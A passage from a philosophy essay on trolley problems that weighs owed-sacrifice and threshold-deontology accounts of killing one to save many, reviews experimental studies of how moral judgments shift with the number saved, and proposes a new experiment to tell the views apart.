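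Tadros's exception also permits more than an absolutist can accept. If the tyrant's innocent prisoner ought to give his life to save a million people, the exception seems to permit shooting him. Pruss can avoid this because he thinks consent makes it permissible to endanger people but not to kill them. A duty to consent can't justify more than consent itself does. The owed-sacrifice view therefore needs the distinction between killing and endangering to keep the ban on intentional killing.

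### Thomson on making others pay

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson concludes that a bystander may not throw the switch, and her argument also depends on what people have a duty to give up. She adds a third option to the case, so that the bystander can let the five die, turn the trolley onto the workman, or turn it onto himself. Thomson thinks that someone who wants to do a good deed and can make the necessary sacrifice himself may not force it on another person, so the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman. But she thinks he may let the five die, because giving his own life to save them would be altruism beyond what duty requires.

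She then rules out the third option, turning the trolley onto the workman. If the bystander wouldn't have turned it onto himself, she says, he can't "decently regard himself as entitled to make someone else pay". If he would have, the workman still hasn't agreed to die and has no duty to. Either way, she concludes, the bystander must leave the switch alone.

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that what I would be willing to suffer doesn't determine what I may do to others. Even if I were too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five people, I would still have to blacken someone else's if that were the only way to save them. Likewise, a president who dodged the draft when young might be in no position to lecture anyone about it, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against one. In an example from Kamm (2013), *Who Turned the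 Trolley?*, I may throw my spare life preserver to five drowning people rather than to one, even though I wouldn't give up a life preserver that I needed myself. Thomson can reply that this is letting someone die, not killing them. But that reply relies on the difference between killing and letting die, not on the principle about bearing the burden of one's own good deeds.

Di Nucci tested whether thinking about self-sacrifice changes people's verdicts on the ordinary switch case. Of the 45 people who answered that case first, 67 per cent said they should turn the trolley. Only 39 per cent of another 75 people said so after answering Thomson's three-option case. A control group of 32 first answered a three-option case with a stranger on each side track, and 56 per cent of them would turn the trolley. Di Nucci concludes that the results support Thomson. However, the crucial difference, between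 39 and 56 per cent, falls just short of statistical significance with groups this small. Even if the difference is real, people may simply have begun to imagine themselves as the workman, a possibility Di Nucci considers.

Shaver also discusses a version of the argument that doesn't depend on what anyone is willing to do. On this version, I may make someone suffer a harm if I would have had a duty to suffer it in their place, but not if suffering it would have gone beyond my duty. This gives the right answer about the toenail. It also agrees with the owed-sacrifice view about the footbridge, if people have a duty to die for a hundred strangers but not for five.

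However, the principle forbids turning the trolley onto the workman, and Shaver thinks we are more confident that turning it is permissible than we are of the principle. He also doubts that the principle has a good rationale. If morality lets me refuse to die for five people because I may favour my own life, that permission doesn't give other people a reason to spare me.

Defenders of the owed-sacrifice view can answer both objections by applying the principle only when someone's body is used as a means, as Quong does. The push is then wrong when it saves five because it uses the bystander, and it stops being wrong when he has a duty to let himself be used. Turning the trolley doesn't use the workman, so it doesn't matter that he has no duty to die. This version of the view is better, but its defenders still have to show that a large rescue creates a duty others can enforce. The toenail example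 doesn't help them much, since Shaver's explanation of it is that five lives outweigh a toenail. If a hundred lives similarly outweigh the bystander's right not to be used, the push is permissible whether or not he has a duty to accept it.

### May the bystander resist?

Kamm distinguishes imposing a burden on someone from requiring them to accept it. She thinks that if one person permissibly turns a trolley towards another, the second may send it back. By contrast, conscripts ordinarily may not resist the draft, even though nobody had to volunteer.

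Whether the man on the bridge has a duty to accept the push helps separate the owed-sacrifice view from threshold deontology. On the owed-sacrifice view, the push is permissible only if he has this duty, in which case it would be wrong for him to cling to the railing. A threshold deontologist can let him cling to it, because the constraint on pushing him might give way without his acquiring a duty to cooperate. When a million lives are at stake, it seems that he ought to let go. At a few hundred, many people might allow both the push and the struggle, which the owed-sacrifice view can't explain.

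The two views also differ over what the pusher owes the bystander afterwards. If he was bound in justice to accept the danger, as in the tunnel, it is unclear what he could complain about. Yet most of us would expect someone who pushed him off a bridge to feel they had done something terrible to him, and Johnson thinks they should. A defender could say that taking by force what someone owes only in charity still infringes their rights. But if saving enough people makes that infringement permissible, the view has a threshold for the right not to be pushed, even though it has none for intentional killing.

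### The number at which the duty begins

If a bystander must die for a hundred strangers but not for five, the duty must begin somewhere, and people can ask why it begins there. Defenders of the owed-sacrifice view have one advantage over threshold deontologists. Nearly everyone thinks we must make small sacrifices for strangers but not every large one, and so already needs some limit on what people have to give up. The owed-sacrifice view uses that limit to explain the push, without adding a number at which the ban on intentional killing stops applying.

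But how much a person must sacrifice depends on what they have to lose. A man of ninety with a few months to live might have a duty to die for fifty strangers, while a mother of three small children might not have one until there were five hundred. If a hundred people were on the track, it would then be permissible to push him and wrong to push her. Many people would accept this as a way to choose between the two when one of them has to die. It is much less attractive as an account of who is protected from being pushed, because it gives the least protection to people who are old, ill or alone. The defender could set the same number for everyone, but it would then be permissible to push some people to their deaths when they had no duty to accept it.

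## How people's judgments change with the number saved

These views are all meant to explain why people's verdict on the push changes when it saves more lives. Experiments confirm that judgments about killing depend on the number saved. But the most careful experiments didn't involve pushing anyone, so it's harder to tell which view best fits people's thinking.

### Early experiments on catastrophes

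*Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006) argues that people judge these cases by rules and not just by emotional reactions. In one of its cases, billions of people will die from a virus unless someone pushes a large man to his death. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) reports that 68 per cent of participants said the push broke a moral rule, but only 24 per cent said it was wrong all things considered.

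If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 per cent thought that the push broke a rule without being wrong. Cook and Johnson would expect that answer, because they hold that the constraint still applies past the threshold. But some participants may have meant only that people normally shouldn't push each other off bridges. And if billions were about to die, the large man might have died anyway.

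Bartels tested much smaller numbers on 71 undergraduates, using 14 dilemmas. In the standard version of each, six people would die unless the participant harmed one person, while in the "catastrophe" version twenty would die. Each participant saw only one version of any dilemma, and Bartels converted their answers to a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average rose from 0.45 in the standard versions to 0.54 in the catastrophes. In the footbridge dilemma it rose from 0.10 to 0.27, but the differences between its versions were not statistically significant.

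Philosophers would hardly call twenty deaths a catastrophe, and some of the dilemmas had other faults. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying. Smothering the baby would save everyone else, but unlike the man on the bridge, the baby will die whatever happens. That dilemma comes from a set that the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) complain that researchers kept using the set although nobody had validated it. In another dilemma from the set, the potential victim is the foreman of a nuclear plant that seems to have broken safety rules, so participants could blame him for the danger.

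In *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Bonnefon and Trémolière (2014) asked whether accepting a killing takes mental effort. According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, people react against killing quickly and emotionally, and need slower reasoning to override that reaction by counting lives. Participants answered under time pressure or while occupied with another task. Accepting a killing became effortless when one death saved as many as 500 people. If so, slower reasoning alone doesn't explain why judgments change at large numbers. However, Ryazanov and colleagues point out that in some of these scenarios, such as the crying-baby case, the victim would have died anyway.

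### Killing one to save two, or a hundred

Ryazanov and colleagues designed their four studies to avoid these problems. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and dropped anyone who failed an attention check.

In the first study, 110 people read about a man called Harry who could save a group from a terrorist attack. For his plan to work, "it is necessary that Robert, a bystander, is killed". Participants said whether Harry should carry out the plan, on a scale from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). Each person saw only one of four versions, which had different numbers.

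To compare certain deaths with uncertain ones, Ryazanov and colleagues calculated an expected ratio:

expected ratio = (number who may be saved × chance of saving them) ÷ (number who may be killed × chance of killing them)

In one version, Harry's plan was certain to save two people and had a 2 per cent chance of killing one. Its expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost is (2 × 1) ÷ (1 × 0.02) = 100, the same as when killing one person is certain to save a hundred.

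| Harry's plan | Expected ratio | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | −2.23 | 26.9% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 48.1% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.20 | 80.0% |
| 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 2.04 | 81.5% |

Support rose with the ratio, and the two plans with a ratio of 100 got almost the same ratings. That similarity is relevant to Pruss's puzzle about repeated pushes, which depends on treating a small risk of killing someone as a fraction of a certain killing. But the study averaged fewer than thirty people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the two plans.

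Some people could still be consequentialists or absolutists, although Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people are neither. If we take the percentages at face value, about 27 per cent would accept any killing that saved more people than it killed, as a consequentialist would. Another 20 per cent would refuse to kill one person even to save a hundred, either because they are absolutists or because their threshold is higher than that. The remaining half or so change their verdict somewhere in between, and we need a theory on which the number matters in this way only to explain their answers. Since each person judged only one plan, we can't tell who belongs to which group.

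### Ratio or difference?

Killing 99 people to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive, so a threshold based on that difference would give the same verdict on both. Participants rated the second plan much higher, which suggests that they cared about the ratio of people saved to people killed. But when Ryazanov and colleagues counted only whether people were for or against each plan, the gap between 26.9 and 48.1 per cent was not statistically significant.

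The second study tested this directly by keeping the ratio of people saved to people killed at two to one. Each of its 135 participants judged a plan to kill one person to save two, ten to save twenty, or a hundred to save two hundred. The shares in favour were 49, 48 and 59 per cent respectively, which did not differ significantly.

Ryazanov and colleagues then repeated the test with a more detailed story and 129 new participants. In the story, someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house. Bob can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field below. This time 80 per cent favoured killing one to save two, 80 per cent favoured killing ten to save twenty, and 77 per cent favoured killing a hundred to save two hundred.

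These results also count somewhat against a straight-line function with a fixed part. Such a function is easier to satisfy in a larger disaster, so support should have risen with scale. But Ryazanov and colleagues admit that both tests were large enough to detect only a fairly strong effect.

In a later chapter, *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, the same researchers (Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues) suggest that it may be rational to go by the ratio of people saved to people killed, because killing a hundred to save two hundred looks like a hundred separate choices to kill one and save two. That is a good reason for a threshold deontologist to prefer a ratio, though it assumes that the scale of a disaster doesn't matter in itself.

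### Uncertain deaths and uncertain rescues

The third study varied the chance that Bob's rocket would kill anyone. Its 616 participants each judged one case, in which the expected ratio of people saved to people killed was 1.25, 2 or 5. In one case, for example, the rocket was certain to kill one person, and in another it had a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred. It would save five in both. Support rose from 72 per cent at the lowest ratio to 88 per cent at the highest. At a given expected ratio, the probability of killing made no significant difference.

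In the fourth study, with 603 participants, the rocket was certain to kill, but the missile might have missed the house. A missile with a 1 per cent chance of hitting five hundred people kills five on average, the same number as a missile that is certain to kill five. This time the probability strongly affected people's judgments. The table shows the share of participants who favoured firing the rocket when the expected ratio was five.

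| Probability of the uncertain outcome | Killing uncertain, rescue certain | Killing certain, rescue uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 91% | 70% |
| 10% | 81% | 67% |
| 1% | 92% | 44% |

The top row describes the same case in both studies, killing one person to save five, so the gap between 86 and 93 per cent gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance. The fall from 93 to 44 per cent is far larger. Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that people would accept the same harm for about half the expected benefit if the benefit were certain.

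They compare this with money, where many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. They also suggest that we have more freedom in how we help people than in whether we harm them, so it is reasonable to prefer a rescue that is sure to work. A simpler explanation is that people don't want anyone to die for nothing. If the missile has only a 1 per cent chance of hitting the house, the person in the field will almost certainly die without saving anybody. Pruss had the same reaction to the trolley that might not get over the hill.

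People's judgments therefore followed the ratio of expected lives saved to expected deaths when the killing was uncertain, but not when the rescue was uncertain. A threshold deontologist who wants to match these judgments needs more than a single threshold for lives saved per expected death.

### Finding each person's cut-off

*Interindividual neural differences in moral decision-making are mediated by alpha power* (Wolff, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues, 2019) measured how each person's verdict changed with the numbers, which none of the studies above did. It used stories like the footbridge case that left the numbers vague. Participants then saw pictures of twelve stick figures divided by a line, with the people they would kill on the left and the people they would save on the right. They had two seconds to say whether killing one group to save the other was acceptable. Each participant saw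 every possible split ten times, and the researchers fitted curves to the answers to find the point where each person switched from yes to no.

Among the 34 people analysed, the cut-offs ranged from one killed for eleven saved to five killed for seven saved. The largest group had the five-to-seven cut-off, and the rest were spread fairly evenly. With twelve figures, five to seven is the closest split that still saves more people than it kills, so the largest group answered just as consequentialists would, and only the others showed the threshold pattern.

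In a second session, people took an average of 902 milliseconds to judge splits near their own cut-off and 763 to judge splits far from it. They may have hesitated because the reasons on each side were nearly equal. But it also takes longer to see the difference between five pictured figures and seven than between ten and two, so the pictures may have caused some of the delay. The design couldn't detect a cut-off higher than eleven saved for each person killed. It also couldn't show whether people were responding to the ratio of saved to killed or to the difference between the two numbers, because with a fixed total of twelve both change together.

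### Which theories predict these answers?

Ryazanov and colleagues say that threshold deontology is the only theory consistent with all their results. It predicts that many people will reject killing one person to save two but accept killing one to save a hundred. The other explanations of how people judge the push should also be tested against this pattern.

Simple weighing of the kind Ross described predicts the same thing. The psychologists Cohen and Ahn propose a theory of this sort, in which people choose whatever has the most value for them personally. Ryazanov and colleagues reply that threshold deontology better explains why people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. But a weighing theory can also explain this, by giving more weight to harm that the agent does.

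Nelkin and colleagues reject another rival, a form of consequentialism that counts killings as worse than natural deaths. The terrorists in Harry's story would be killing people too, so on this theory he should kill one to prevent two killings just as readily as to prevent a hundred. This is a good argument against a theory that counts everyone's killings equally, but not against one on which Harry should count a killing of his own as ten times worse than one he fails to prevent. On that theory, he should kill one to save a hundred but not to save two.

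Some evidence suggests that people weigh lives instead of applying a fixed ratio. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave people a dilemma about sacrificing civilians to save soldiers in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reply to Greene* that participants could sacrifice some of the civilians to save more soldiers, though not as many as possible. Many did, and their choices passed a test economists use to check whether someone's decisions fit one stable set of preferences.

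If each civilian's death saves the same number of soldiers, the ratio of soldiers saved to civilians killed stays the same, so a ratio threshold permits either all of the killings or none. Someone who stops halfway seems to give more weight to each further civilian death. A threshold deontologist could answer that killing becomes optional once the threshold is passed, so people may stop wherever they like, but that doesn't explain why their choices were so orderly.

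The endangerment view makes a different prediction for the first study. People who followed it would reject Harry's plan however many it saved, because the plan requires Robert to die. But support rose from 48 per cent when the plan saved two people to 80 per cent when it saved a hundred. This is the best evidence so far that many people would accept an intentional killing if it saved enough people. It isn't conclusive, because participants weren't told why Robert has to die and may have pictured him as a bystander caught in an explosion meant for the terrorists.

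The missile studies don't help decide between the two views. The deaths in the field play no part in stopping the missile, so someone who accepts an absolute ban on intentional killing can still use proportionality to judge whether Bob should fire.

In the two versions of the second study, 49 per cent accepted killing one to save two when the plan required a bystander's death, compared with 80 per cent when the death was a side effect. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the extra detail in the missile story explains the gap. Double effect would also predict a gap in this direction. The two stories differ both in detail and in whether the plan required the death, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

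Other research does suggest that the role of the death matters. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected many answers online and found that these fitted double effect, with little variation by age, gender or education. But a threshold deontologist can also believe that more lives must be saved to justify a death the plan requires than one it merely causes. To tell the two views apart, we need to know whether support for a required death keeps rising as the number saved gets very large.

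### An experiment that would separate the views

A suitable experiment would use the same push in both kinds of case. In one version, the man's weight will stop the trolley. In the other, he is too light to stop it but is wearing a faulty device that will apply the trolley's brakes only if he dies. In both, the agent pushes him in front of the trolley knowing that he will die. There is no tyrant to blame or encourage, so the main difference is whether the plan requires a death. Different groups would read that the push saves five people, fifty, five hundred, five thousand or a million.

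| If people's judgments follow | When his weight stops the trolley | When his death stops the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold deontology | Support rises with the number saved | Support rises with the number saved |
| Plain weighing | Support rises with the number saved | Support rises with the number saved |
| The endangerment view | Support rises with the number saved | Support stays low |

Each participant should judge only one case. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016) found that people who considered the switch and footbridge cases together rejected the distinction between intended and incidental harm, although most people's separate verdicts seem to follow it. People who read both versions of the new case might likewise give the same answer to both for the sake of consistency.

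The groups would have to be much larger than in the first Harry study. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or 1,700 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 65 per cent.

Researchers should also ask participants how likely they thought the man was to die. Ryazanov and colleagues note that participants often replace a stated certainty with their own estimate. Someone may imagine the heavy man surviving the collision, but the light man has to die for the plan to work. If people were more willing to push the heavy man only because they thought he might survive, the result would be evidence about risk rather than intention.

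Some people may also refuse to push because they dislike intervening at all. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a variant in which a man is already falling in front of the trolley, and his body will stop it unless someone saves him by grabbing his arm. Anyone who objects to using him to save five should want to grab him, but someone who prefers not to act will neither grab him nor push in the original case. Adding this variant would help show whether large numbers overcome an objection to killing or just a reluctance to get involved.

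The main comparison can't distinguish threshold deontology from weighing, but a further question might distinguish weighing from Cook's view. Researchers could ask people who think the push is wrong whether there is also anything wrong with letting the others die. Cook thinks there isn't, but on a weighing view there is.

Researchers could also test the owed-sacrifice view by asking people who approve of the push whether the man would be wrong to cling to the railing.

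### Judgments as evidence

Ryazanov and colleagues appeal to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. They don't think a majority can settle what is right. On this method, people's verdicts are evidence for a principle, but we can reject some of them if the principle is plausible enough on other grounds. An absolutist can therefore accept these results and reply that the participants were mistaken about Harry.

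The results are more damaging to Cook's idea that shared intuitions set the threshold, because people's answers depend so much on the story. Nearly half of the participants would let Harry kill one person to save two. In *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, a 2026 study of Venezuelan students, 16 of 88 would push someone off the footbridge, while 74 of 88 in another group would pull the lever that diverts the trolley. Averaging intuitions would give one threshold for Harry and a much higher one for the push. A threshold deontologist could say that the push is a more serious wrong than Harry's plan, but it is hard to see why, since both involve killing an innocent bystander to save others.

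Judgments also vary with age and with whether people decide alone or in a group. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making* (2024), 55 per cent of adolescents and 24 per cent of adults would push the man in the footbridge case when deciding alone. In groups, 61 per cent of adolescents would push him, but only 3 per cent of adults. Whether pushing him is right surely doesn't depend on whether the person deciding has discussed it with others, so at least some of these judgments must reflect something other than the merits of the case.

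In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), participants made trolley-style choices that affected other people's actual earnings, with different numbers of people on each track. Their answers to imaginary trolley cases four or five years earlier helped predict their choices. Losing money is very different from dying, but the finding suggests that people bring fairly stable attitudes to these dilemmas.

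Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss whether such dilemmas reveal people's moral theories. Conway argues that they don't show whether ordinary people are deontologists or utilitarians. Someone can approve of killing one person to save a hundred without having any view about what happens to the ban on killing. People's answers still matter to a philosopher who defends a theory by saying that it agrees with common sense. If people were just as willing to push the man whose death applies the brakes as the man whose weight stops the trolley, the endangerment view could still be correct, but its defenders would have to explain why we should trust the common verdict about one man and not the other.
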